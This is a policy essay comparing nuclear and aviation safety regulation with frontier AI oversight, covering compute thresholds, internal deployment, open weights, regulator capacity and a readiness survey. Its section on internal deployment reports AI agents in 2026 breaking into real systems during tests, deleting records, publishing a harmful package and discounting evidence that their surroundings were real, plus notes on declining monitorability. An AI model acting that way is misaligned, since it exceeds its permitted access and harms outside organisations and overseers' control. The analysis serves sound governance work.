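Between October 2020 and February 2021 the FAA reassessed Mexico's aviation regulator, the Agencia Federal de Aviación Civil (AFAC), and found that it fell below ICAO's minimum standards in several areas. On 25 May 2021 it moved Mexico to Category 2. According to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021), that rating means a country's laws are inadequate or its regulator lacks essentials such as technical expertise, trained staff or inspection procedures.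 Nuclear peer reviewers often find similar weaknesses in newcomers.

Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. American airlines had to stop selling tickets under their own names on Mexican airlines' flights, and the FAA scrutinized those flights more closely. The Mexican government was responsible for the weak regulator, but the country's airlines lost business because of it, so they had a reason to press for a better one. A company building a nuclear plant has no such reason unless its lenders demand a stronger regulator.

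The FAA also helped Mexico recover by signing technical assistance agreements with AFAC and repeatedly sending experts over the next two years. Mexico regained Category 1 on 14 September 2023, almost 28 months after losing it, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023).

Three years later Mexico had air safety problems again. *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* (The Rio Times, 2026) reported in October that American auditors had found 21 gaps, which Mexico had until December to fix. *Desaira México alertas aéreas* (Montañez Romero, 2026) puts the number at 19 and reports that the main problems were again too little money, too few technical staff and poor training.

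In October, facing the threat of another downgrade, Mexico's transport minister, Jesús Esteva, promised AFAC a much larger budget and 100 more operational staff, according to airliners.de's *FAA-Herabstufung* (2026). But in early December the finance ministry was still holding back part of the regulator's 1.4 billion pesos (roughly $80 million) until AFAC had hired specialists. Mexico planned to answer the findings on 16 December and expected the result in February 2027.

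The return of the same problems suggests that Mexico improved its regulator enough to pass in 2023 and then neglected it, although stricter auditing could also explain the new findings. Repeated audits are valuable because a nuclear newcomer that has a competent regulator when it signs its contract may still underfund that regulator ten years later, when the plant is ready to run.

Thailand took much longer to recover. The FAA downgraded it in 2015, partly because its regulator had too few technical officers, and did not restore its Category 1 rating until April 2025, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). A penalty can give a government a reason to act, but the government still needs trained people.

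### Why nuclear power has no equivalent

Aviation has a binding sequencing norm, at least on routes to the United States. A country's airlines cannot begin new US services while the country's regulator is in Category 2. They can still fly at home and to any other country that accepts them, so the rule controls access to the US market rather than whether airlines can start flying.

The United States can enforce this because foreign airlines need its permission to land. A nuclear plant usually sells its electricity at home, which requires no foreign permission. A supplier could in principle withhold the plant's fuel and spare parts until the regulator improved, but the supplier would lose income and the customer might lose a large share of its electricity. A freeze on new air routes is a milder penalty, so the threat of one is easier to believe.

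Refusing a sale is also expensive, because a reactor supplier that requires a competent regulator may lose a contract worth more than $10 billion to a rival that does not require one. Suppliers could avoid this only by all agreeing to require one, as they have largely done for safeguards against the spread of nuclear weapons. The FAA has no such rivals. When it downgrades a country, American airlines lose some ticket sales, but no other country can offer access to American airports.

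The United States also has a direct interest in foreign aviation safety, because its citizens fly on foreign airlines and those airlines' aircraft pass over its cities. Radiation from a nuclear accident can cross borders too, but the people most at risk live near the plant and in neighbouring countries, while the reactor's supplier may be thousands of kilometres away.

Bangladesh is subject to both systems. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) listed its aviation regulator in Category 2 in April 2025, so the country's airlines could not start flights to the United States. The rating does not assess Bangladesh's nuclear regulator, but if that regulator were equally weak, no foreign authority could impose a comparable penalty.

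A disadvantage of the American system is that one country both judges the others and punishes them. The FAA downgraded Russia in April 2022, two months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, saying that Russia's regulator did not comply with ICAO standards (FAA 2022). The United States had already closed its airspace to Russian aircraft, so the downgrade had little immediate effect on flights. Even if the finding was correct, Russia could easily dismiss it as political.

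The FAA has tried to make the programme more open. In September 2022 it announced more contact with foreign regulators before and after assessments. After questions about that policy, the government invited comments on further changes, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Request for comments on proposed changes to the IASA Program*. The FAA also assesses large and powerful countries such as India, whose regulator it scheduled for an audit from 16 to 20 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *US FAA begins 5-day audit of DGCA’s safety oversight system* (2026).

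Lithuania has come closest to using market access against a nuclear newcomer. It considered the Belarusian plant unsafe, and the plant is about 50 kilometres from Vilnius. Lithuania stopped buying electricity from Belarus when the first reactor started supplying power in November 2020. Belarus lost an export market but kept the plant running, because it could use the electricity at home.

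## What would count as the reactor in AI

A rule requiring a state to have a competent AI regulator first would have to specify what the regulator must precede. Nuclear power has obvious milestones. A government signs a contract, builders pour concrete at a known address, and years later workers load the fuel. The reactor cannot release radiation until it is fueled, so a regulator can leave its strictest checks until just before fuel loading.

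AI development has no break between building and running like the one in a nuclear project. A developer orders chips, trains a model on them, tests the model and uses it internally, then sells access to it and sometimes publishes the weights. Any of these steps could be the deadline for having a regulator in place. If the deadline is later, the regulator will know more about the model, but the model may already have done harm.

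### Belfield's four phases

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) divides the growth of domestic regulation into four phases, which is the closest thing to a published order of steps.

In phase 1, developers tell the government about a planned frontier training run. Later they also submit a risk assessment, and eventually they may need approval before they start. The assessment could be a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear operators submit. Phase 2 covers protection of the training process and the weights from spies and thieves. In phase 3, auditors receive reports on how the largest data centres use their chips, and inspectors may eventually visit. In phase 4, before release, developers share the results of safety tests, independent bodies run their own, and in time the regulator decides whether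 a high-risk model may go on the market. It could demand more tests, more safeguards or further training first.

A government would ask for a little under each heading at first and more as models became more dangerous, so the numbered phases do not follow the life of a single model. Belfield's regulator can therefore develop alongside the industry. Belfield does not say how competent the regulator must be before a developer may take the next step, the question that most of the IAEA's guidance addresses.

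Avin's *AI Regulation* comes closer to a sequencing norm. It is a flow chart of the steps from a developer wanting to train a large model to the model's open release, and it lists the institutions those steps depend on. These include a law establishing a national regulator, a licensing process for high-risk training, and a state able to detect and prosecute unlicensed runs, all three of which Avin marked as "not started". The chart shows what has to exist for regulation to work, but it includes no rule that a state must hold back its developers until those institutions exist.

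| Step in AI | Closest nuclear step | Belfield's phases | Can the step be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a large cluster | Signing the contract | Phase 3 | Yes, the owner can resell the chips or use them for other work |
| Starting a large training run | Starting construction | Phases 1 and 2 | Yes, if nobody has copied the weights |
| Using the model inside the developer | Commissioning with fuel | No phase of its own | The developer can stop the use, but not always repair the damage |
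| Offering the model to the public | Commercial operation | Phase 4 | Mostly, because the developer can withdraw access |
| Releasing the weights | None | Phase 4, not treated separately | No |

### Ordering a large computing cluster

A computing cluster for frontier training costs billions of dollars and needs its own buildings and power supply. Ordering one is the step most like signing a contract for a reactor, because it commits a great deal of money before anything dangerous exists. The regulator would have to decide whether the buyer can keep the site secure and will declare what it trains there, since there would be no model to judge yet.

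Unlike a reactor vessel, which has one use, a cluster of chips can train a new model, serve the customers of an old one or run scientific simulations, so it is hard to judge the danger from the chip order alone.

A developer can also train a large model without owning any chips, by renting them in another country. Belfield describes American rules that required reports on large data centres at home and large foreign jobs on American companies' computers, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind them in January 2025. In Avin's scheme, the company that rents out the computers must know who its customers are and turn away developers on a sanctions list. The rental company is then responsible for a check that the developer's own state may be unable or unwilling to make.

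Belfield suggests that auditors look for undeclared training runs by sending mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use and doesn't read anyone's data. The check works only on chips the auditor knows about, so the regulator needs a record of large clusters before it can look for secret training on them.

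### Starting a large training run

Most governments that regulate frontier models have chosen training compute as the trigger. Belfield concedes that regulating dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but developers often discover these only after training a model, or even after releasing it, whereas they can calculate the training compute beforehand.

The EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP could pose systemic risks, and it gives the model's provider extra duties. The threshold still applies because the July 2026 amendments to the Act rolled back nothing already in force, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, and the rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. Belfield treats a higher figure, 10²⁶ FLOP, as the emerging standard, and California used it in its frontier AI law of September 2025.

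An illustration shows how quickly a large cluster passes these figures. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and keeps them usefully busy 40 per cent of the time. Together they perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

and they reach the EU threshold after

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 250,000 seconds

or about three days. They pass 10²⁶ after 29 days, and by the end of a 90-day run they have performed about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 2,000 such chips would also reach the EU threshold, but it would need nearly five months.

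According to WilmerHale (2025), a law firm, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of discovering that its model has reached the threshold. If the developer in the illustration discovered this only when the model reached the threshold, and took the full two weeks to give notice, training would already have used almost six times the threshold amount of compute by then. A regulator that first hears of a run in its third week cannot approve the start, so a sequencing norm would have to use the planned total, which a careful developer knows while still planning the run.

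Deciding whether to approve a planned model would be hard, because the regulator could review its size, expected capabilities, security arrangements and testing plans, but not the finished model. A nuclear regulator deciding on a construction licence also judges something that does not exist yet, but it has a detailed design and physics good enough to predict how that design will behave. AI developers can predict fairly well how much a bigger model will improve on average, but much less well which dangerous skills it will gain.

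Avin deals with this by splitting the training into steps. The developer trains a small version, has outsiders evaluate it, and repeats this with successively larger versions. If a version behaves in an unexpected and risky way, the developer stops and reports it to the regulator. Each evaluation is a hold point in the nuclear sense. Hold points would help a new regulator more than one big decision at the start would, because each smaller version provides evidence about the next.

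The relationship between compute and capability also changes over time. Belfield wants the threshold to rise so that it covers only a few frontier systems, but better training methods keep lowering the compute needed for any given capability. If they halved it every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. A newcomer state could then train a model as capable as those that first alarmed governments while staying well below the raised threshold.

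Whether this matters depends on what the threshold is for. If the worry is about new and poorly understood capabilities, it makes sense for the threshold to track the most advanced models. If the worry is that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as training gets cheaper, unless defences have improved or similar models are already freely available. The EU can partly address this because the Commission can change the threshold and single out individual models for their size, training data, test results or market reach.

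The main danger during a training run has usually been theft. A developer that doesn't like what it sees can stop the run and delete the weights, but this reverses the training only if nobody else has a copy. A thief who copies the weights has in effect released the model, whatever the regulator would have decided later. According to Belfield, no developer in 2024 met even the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. A developer at that level could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff. The security checks in Belfield's phase 2 therefore have to come before training, even though Belfield numbers them after the risk assessment.

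### Using the model inside the developer

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model available only within the company that developed it. Apollo, which studies AI risks, regards automated AI research as one of the most consequential uses, because a model that helps build its successor can affect every later model. A regulator overseeing internal deployment would have to decide which outside systems the model may reach, who monitors it, and whether they can stop it in time.

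Events in 2026 showed that a model can do harm before anyone outside the company can use it. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, described four cases that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each, a Claude model was taking a type of cybersecurity test that Anthropic regularly runs before release. The instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests and left the connection open. The models broke into real organisations' systems. One downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, and another published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed.

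Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as mainly operational failures, because the models kept describing the real internet as simulated. After closer study, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but when Anthropic replayed that case, the model usually continued the attack.

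Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious, so a regulator relying on the same tests would have had none either. Anthropic also took until August to find an incident from January, because its first search had missed some of the records. It then searched about 481 million more and found no other case as serious. This is Anthropic's own account, though it has given METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to investigate.

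Anthropic believes none of the four cases would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. A regulator can check whether a test environment is sealed without understanding how a model reasons. In these cases, that check would have been more useful than a sophisticated judgement about the model.

The danger extends to public bodies that test models. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the harmful package, had also taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the model had been given internet access deliberately this time. A regulator that wants to examine dangerous models needs secure facilities before it receives the first one.

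On 19 June 2026, an agent belonging to OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, was researching medical spending and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public model.

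OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It wrote to the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, using an inbox for tips from the public. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days later. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the government then made the breach public and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response. Australia now plans an AI safety law for 2027.

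OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and none of these incidents came near the damage of a reactor accident, but they are evidence about when harm can start and how far it can travel. Radiation sets off alarms at the plant, and its effects usually weaken with distance. Here an American company's agent entered an Australian computer system, and neither the company nor the Australian agency reacted for weeks. A strict Australian licensing authority would have helped little, because OpenAI did not need Australia's permission to train or run the agent. Only a regulator in the developer's own country could have checked it beforehand.

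It is unclear whether existing law covers this step. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and OpenAI reported that a research model it used only internally had played the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, considers whether the EU AI Act applies to such a model and warns companies not to assume that it doesn't. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, had found four readings of the Act that would cover internal use, but also several possible objections, including an exception for scientific research and development. A regulator would struggle to make a developer wait at this step while the two still disagree about whether the law requires it.

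### Offering the model to the public

At this step the regulator can examine a finished model. The regulator has to decide whether the tests were good enough, whether the safeguards hold when users try to get round them, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If things go wrong later, the developer can usually withdraw the model, because customers use it on the developer's computers, but users keep whatever they have already learned or built with its help.

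The EU has come furthest here. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The amended law, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives this work to the Commission's AI Office. The office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the provider's documents do not settle the question. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts.

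These powers are stronger than those of an AI safety institute. But unlike a nuclear operator starting a reactor, a provider does not need prior approval to launch a model. It is up to the Commission to notice a problem and act.

Some critics of the nuclear comparison would put the main control at launch. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, prefer the US Food and Drug Administration's model of staged launches, thorough audits and risk assessments. A staged launch suits AI well because a developer can start with a few users and learn from their experience. Avin's chart also includes one. As the only control, however, it would have come too late for the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. Drug regulation itself starts before launch. An American company must submit its plans to the FDA before it first tests a new drug on people, and the agency can stop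 the trial.

### Releasing the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. Anyone with a copy can retrain the model and remove its safeguards, so the regulator would have to judge both the model as it is and whatever others might turn it into. New techniques may also make the model more useful to criminals long after the regulator's decision.

Avin puts open release last. For some years after launch, only the developer would offer the model, much as a drug company holds a patent before others may sell generics. An outside auditor would then reassess the model in light of that experience. If it seemed safe enough, the developer or someone else could publish the weights, and if not, a national body or an international consortium would take the model over. The delay gives the regulator evidence it could not get otherwise. But it would deprive researchers and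 smaller companies of models they can inspect and run themselves, and many of those models would be obsolete by the time the period ended.

Belfield's release gate covers high-risk models in general and does not set a higher standard for open weights. There is a good case for setting one. A regulator can correct a mistaken approval of a model that runs on the developer's computers, so it can approve such a model on less evidence than it would need for open weights, which cannot be recalled once released. A new regulator with little confidence in its own judgement has even more reason to keep weights closed until it has learned more.

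### A state that only adapts a model

Many states will never train a frontier model. Suppose a ministry downloads an open-weight model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, which its developer trained on 10 trillion tokens, and trains it further on 1 billion tokens of its own documents. By the usual rule of thumb the ministry needs

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

or about one part in 17,000 of the EU threshold. With 100 of the chips from the earlier illustration, the work would take just over four hours. The ministry has ordered no large cluster and crossed no training threshold, yet it now has a model that can behave differently from the original and may have lost some of its safeguards.

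CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that under European law, someone who modifies a model enough can become its provider and take on a provider's duties. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the compute used to train the original. For the ministry's model this would be 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 3,000 times what the ministry used. The rule spares small users a lot of paperwork, but it is based on compute, and a few hours of training can be enough to weaken a safeguard.

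Under the nuclear rule, a newcomer that buys a proven foreign reactor still needs its own regulator, because it will run the plant. By the same logic, a state that uses an AI model built abroad should have a regulator before it puts the model to work, say in a benefits office or a power grid. The regulator would have to decide what data and systems the model may access and who is responsible for its mistakes.

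Yet a full licensing authority would be disproportionate here. Anyone in the world could download the same model, so the ministry's copy adds little to the general danger. The risks it does add are local, and the state's existing regulators for health, finance or energy may be better placed to handle them than a body built to judge frontier training. The state also had no say in the most important decision, which was the original developer's decision to publish the weights.

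### The objection that AI is intangible

Afina and Lewis reject the nuclear comparison at a more basic level. Nuclear weapons require special materials that are hard to obtain and leave traces inspectors can measure, so governments can block a weapons programme by controlling those materials. AI is mostly software, has countless ordinary uses, and spreads further through open-source models. Afina and Lewis consider it "difficult, if not impossible, to contain".

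Making a frontier model takes large physical infrastructure, even though the model itself is not physical. Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, point out that all computation takes time, space and energy, and that the infrastructure behind AI needs guarding much as a nuclear plant does. According to Belfield, training GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 10,000 times as much as GPT-2 four years earlier. Belfield adds that another increase of that size was possible by 2030, that the data centre for it would draw 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce, and that only five to ten companies could afford to compete.

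Belfield adds that the AI chip supply chain is narrower than the nuclear one. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the goods that nuclear exporters control, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. By these measures, a frontier training run is easier to find than a small enrichment plant.

The reply holds for ordering a cluster and training on it, because a government can hardly overlook either on its own territory. But the weights, once they exist, fit on a few storage drives and can leave the building unnoticed, so the objection is right about them. Belfield accepts that the trained model is intangible and therefore wants to focus on the training run. Belfield also says the argument would weaken if bigger models stopped getting better, if the electricity for such data centres proved hard to concentrate in one place, or if improved methods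 let developers train with less compute or across many scattered sites.

Afina and Lewis argue mainly against the kind of inspections the IAEA uses to catch secret weapons programmes. The newcomer rule requires only that a state know what developers on its own territory are doing and have a regulator ready for it. The state can use tax records, planning permits and electricity bills to help find out what they are doing. Their objection is stronger against any international check on whether the state has followed the rule honestly.

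They also wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, made the milder point that the bombs dropped on Japan had shown everyone what nuclear weapons could do, while experts still disagreed about whether and how AI might threaten global security. The incidents of 2026 do not settle that disagreement. But the risk that an accident could seriously harm people who had no say in the project was enough to justify a nuclear regulator, whether or not reactors threatened humanity's survival. A government can accept that AI poses the same kind of risk without taking a position on extinction.

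### Choosing the deadline

The IAEA's reasons for setting its deadline at the contract also support having an AI regulator at work by the time the first large cluster is ordered. The regulator would then have some time during construction and delivery to prepare for its first decision on a training run.

The counterpart of fuel loading would be the first time a model runs with any possible route to outside systems, whether in training, testing or daily work. A regulator could not approve every such run, since Anthropic alone had hundreds of millions of records to search. It could instead license the facility where models run, as a nuclear regulator licenses a plant and then inspects it. The developer would have to show that its test environments are sealed, that someone is monitoring them, and that it will report an escape within days. A regulator with a few dozen good security engineers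 could start licensing facilities well before it could judge a safety case for the model itself.

A deadline tied to a chip order would not apply to states that rent chips abroad. For those states, the deadline would have to be the start of the first training run above the threshold, which would leave the regulator almost no time to prepare unless the developer must announce its plans well in advance.

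## Whether a new AI regulator could be competent in time

The UAE's nuclear regulator, FANR, issued its first operating licence almost ten and a half years after it was founded. All four reactors it had to judge were of one design, which Korean regulators had already reviewed. An AI regulator founded when its country orders a large cluster might have only a year or two before the first big training run, and every model it had to judge would be new. In that time it could probably learn to check a site's security and a developer's test environments, but it could hardly learn to judge on its own whether a new frontier model is safe, because even the most experienced institutes cannot yet do that reliably.

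### No reference plant for a new model

A state that imports a finished AI model can rely on foreign findings more fully than a nuclear newcomer can rely on those from a reference plant. Reactors of the same design differ in their sites, welds and crews, but copies of a model's weights are identical, so what a foreign institute learns about one copy is true of the imported one. The importing state's regulator could concentrate on what differs at home, such as the safeguards, the local language and the outside systems the model can reach. FANR used Korea's reviews in much the same way.

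A state whose own developers train a frontier model lacks this help. Its closest equivalent to a reference plant is an earlier or smaller model made by the same method, which is a poor guide to the dangerous skills a larger model will gain.

Testing the finished model only partly makes up for this. A test can reveal a dangerous ability, but it cannot prove that the model has none, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way, or someone may later give the model better tools or more training. Rare misbehaviour is also easy to miss. Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 10,000 tasks. The chance that 1,000 test tasks reveal nothing is

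(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

or 90 per cent. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will do harm about 100 times a day. The real odds may be worse, since the calculation assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

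A regulator's knowledge of a particular model also loses value quickly. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. If a regulator takes a year to work out how to handle a closed model's hacking skills, anyone may by then be able to download a model with similar skills. By contrast, FANR could use what it learned about Barakah's first reactor for the other three, and for decades of operation.

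### What a new regulator could borrow

Test results from other organizations are the easiest thing for a new regulator to borrow. Besides AISI, the obvious source is the American institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

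A government can stop publishing test results, however. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) asked two senior White House officials about reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings from tests of frontier models. If those reports were right, any foreign regulator relying on the findings lost them without having a say. An AI regulator would therefore want a formal agreement, like FANR's with the Korean regulator. The developer might also have to consent, because CAISSI works with companies through voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

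A government that shares its AI tests with a new regulator abroad may also have an interest in selling its country's AI there. A March presentation by NIST (2026) listed shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI" among CAISI's focus areas. A nuclear newcomer faces the same problem when it takes advice from the vendor country's regulator. The American tests may be sound, but a regulator that relies on them should be able to repeat a few itself.

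Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) report in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* that institutes from several countries have formed a network and tested AI agents together. They warn that testers can reach different conclusions about the same model if they use different benchmarks or different ways of trying to make it misbehave. A regulator therefore needs to know how a foreign institute ran a test before it can use the result. Qiao and colleagues suggest that countries begin by comparing methods and testing together, and only gradually explore accepting each other's results. Nuclear regulators likewise draw on each other's reviews, but each makes its own licensing decisions.

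Experienced people are harder to find. FANR could recruit from abroad because other countries had been regulating reactors for decades, whereas hardly anyone has spent a career regulating AI. Institutes hire from universities and from the companies whose models they test. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, according to AISI. These people know the technology well, but some may want to return to the companies. CAISI employs only US citizens, according to NIST, so it cannot recruit from abroad as FANR did, and other countries will find it harder to place officials there to learn the work.

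Rules are the easiest thing to copy. A government could adapt the EU's AI Act, or South Korea's AI Basic Act, which came into force in January 2026. But FANR also had the IAEA's detailed safety standards to build on, and the UAE's nuclear law obliges it to take such standards into account, as the IAEA noted in 2011. AI has no equally mature standards. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) said that AI's capabilities had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. The institute hoped to help establish best practice that might later inform formal standards. Until such standards exist, a copied law can oblige developers to follow good practice, but the regulator will have to decide for itself what counts as good practice.

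### How large the existing institutes are

Britain built its testing team about as fast as the UAE built FANR. AISI has more than 100 technical staff three years after its founding, and FANR had 153 employees in total after a little over three years. FANR had 241 employees by 2018, according to Emirates 24/7, which cited the regulator's annual report, and it has hardly grown since. It therefore reached full size within about nine years, before it had to decide on its first operating licence.

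FANR and AISI have very different workloads. FANR's main job is Barakah, though it also licenses radiation sources in medicine and industry. In 2025 it spent almost 1,300 person-days on 36 inspections at the plant, and it has qualified more than 90 inspectors since it began, according to Aletihad. AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, covered more than 30 frontier systems.

The American institute has a much smaller budget than FANR. A letter from members of Congress, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), puts its latest funding at $10 million, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI work. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) gives $11 million, and a request for $28 million in the 2027 financial year. FANR's budget a decade earlier was about $75 million, for a country with a single nuclear plant. Jay Obernolte, a member of Congress who wants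 to establish the institute in law, said it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

Even that cost would be about 1 per cent of the price of a $10 billion computing cluster, so money would not stop a state that can afford frontier training from hiring people to oversee it. As in nuclear power, the shortage is mainly of people and time to train them.

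Despite its experience, AISI paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations after the agent incident that it reported in August. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests live, and reconsidered how it designed the tests. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped, and by 1 October, after a pause of a month or two, AISI could resume most of its evaluations. It published its changes so that others could learn from them. A new regulator can copy these precautions before it tests its first dangerous model, but it will also need engineers who notice when one of the precautions has failed.

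### A readiness assessment of 24 countries

The assessment by Qiao and colleagues is the broadest recent attempt to measure how well governments are prepared. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published it in November 2026. The sample includes the nuclear newcomers Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the UAE and Viet Nam.

The researchers divided readiness into six dimensions and 22 indicators, which they assessed by checking 130 facts. They asked, for example, whether a country has a regulator with legal powers over AI, and whether anyone there has published the results of attacking a particular model. They then placed the country in one of five tiers for each indicator, S (the highest), A, B, C or D. Tier S or A meant that the country had "relatively stable arrangements". Laws and institutions counted if they existed on 31 August 2026, and actions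 such as enforcement counted if they had taken place since January 2024. General laws on data or cybersecurity counted only if they specifically covered AI.

The table gives two indicators from each dimension, with the share of the 24 countries that had relatively stable arrangements.

| Dimension | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | Setting and updating standards: about two thirds | Laws, policies and ethical rules: more than half |
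| Technical safety and evaluation | Safety research: nearly half | Control over deployment: about a fifth |
| Verification and compliance | Independent verification: more than 40% | Incident reporting: about a quarter |
| Risk monitoring and response | Spotting new risks: about two thirds | Responding to incidents: around 40% |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | Managing what AI agents may do: about a third | Dividing responsibility: about a quarter |
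| Coordinated governance and capacity building | Taking part in international bodies: more than half | Sharing risk information across borders: under 30% |

Countries are better at creating institutions than at testing models or checking what developers do. Fewer than 40 per cent of countries had stable arrangements for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and for testing whole systems. High-income countries did substantially better overall than the rest. Similarly, IAEA reviewers keep finding that nuclear newcomers often have the law ready before they have the staff.

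The figure for control over deployment is the most relevant to a regulator's power to stop a project. To reach tier A, a country needed at least one case in which an authority had begun to suspend, withdraw or restrict an AI system. About five countries qualified. But decisions by data-protection and consumer authorities counted, so a country could meet that condition by suspending a chatbot over privacy, without being able to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A country whose developers always complied with its regulator could not have reached the top two tiers.

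The assessment also measures whole countries rather than their regulators. It counts work by businesses and universities as well as by government, and its sources for red teaming include the safety documents that developers publish with their models. A country with strong AI companies can therefore do well on the red-teaming indicator even if its government cannot test any models.

Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that they used only public information, and they did not treat a lack of evidence for an arrangement as proof that it was missing. Relying on public information probably exaggerates how far institutions are ahead of testing, since governments publish their laws but may keep test results secret. The researchers chose the countries partly because information about them was available, and do not extend the findings to others. They also decline to rank countries or give them overall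 scores, so nobody could use the results to certify jurisdictions. Most of the writing group came from Chinese institutions and China was one of the countries assessed, but the main finding concerns the whole sample and does not make any government look good.

### Who could stop a model in the UAE?

The UAE is developing AI on a scale that would justify a regulator. It is building Stargate UAE, a data centre cluster in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt, inside a campus planned for 5 gigawatts. In February 2026 Aletihad reported that the first 200 megawatts were due that year. If each chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, 200 megawatts can run 100,000 chips. Developers using a cluster of that size could pass the EU's compute threshold in about three days. Some of the electricity is to be nuclear, so they may soon train models on power from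 the plant that FANR once delayed.

The state also makes its own models. On 3 September 2026, Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released K2 Horizon, a family of six models with up to 375 billion parameters (MBZUAI, 2026). It published the weights, code and training data under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. The announcement compares the largest model with leading open-weight models, so that model is probably less dangerous than the best closed ones. It may also have needed less compute than its size suggests, because it uses only 23 billion parameters for each token. By the usual rule of thumb, it would have reached the EU threshold only if trained on about 72 trillion tokens. But nobody can recall the weights, and the announcement mentions neither a safety review nor official approval.

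The newest candidate for an AI regulator is the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which the government announced 81 days before that release. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, the authority will propose laws, set standards for managing AI and ensure compliance "across federal entities". The announcement mentions no power over how developers train or release models. Its chairman is the minister for AI. The authority must also lead the national AI strategy and help the digital economy contribute more to GDP, and a nuclear regulator with those tasks would fail the IAEA's test of effective independence.

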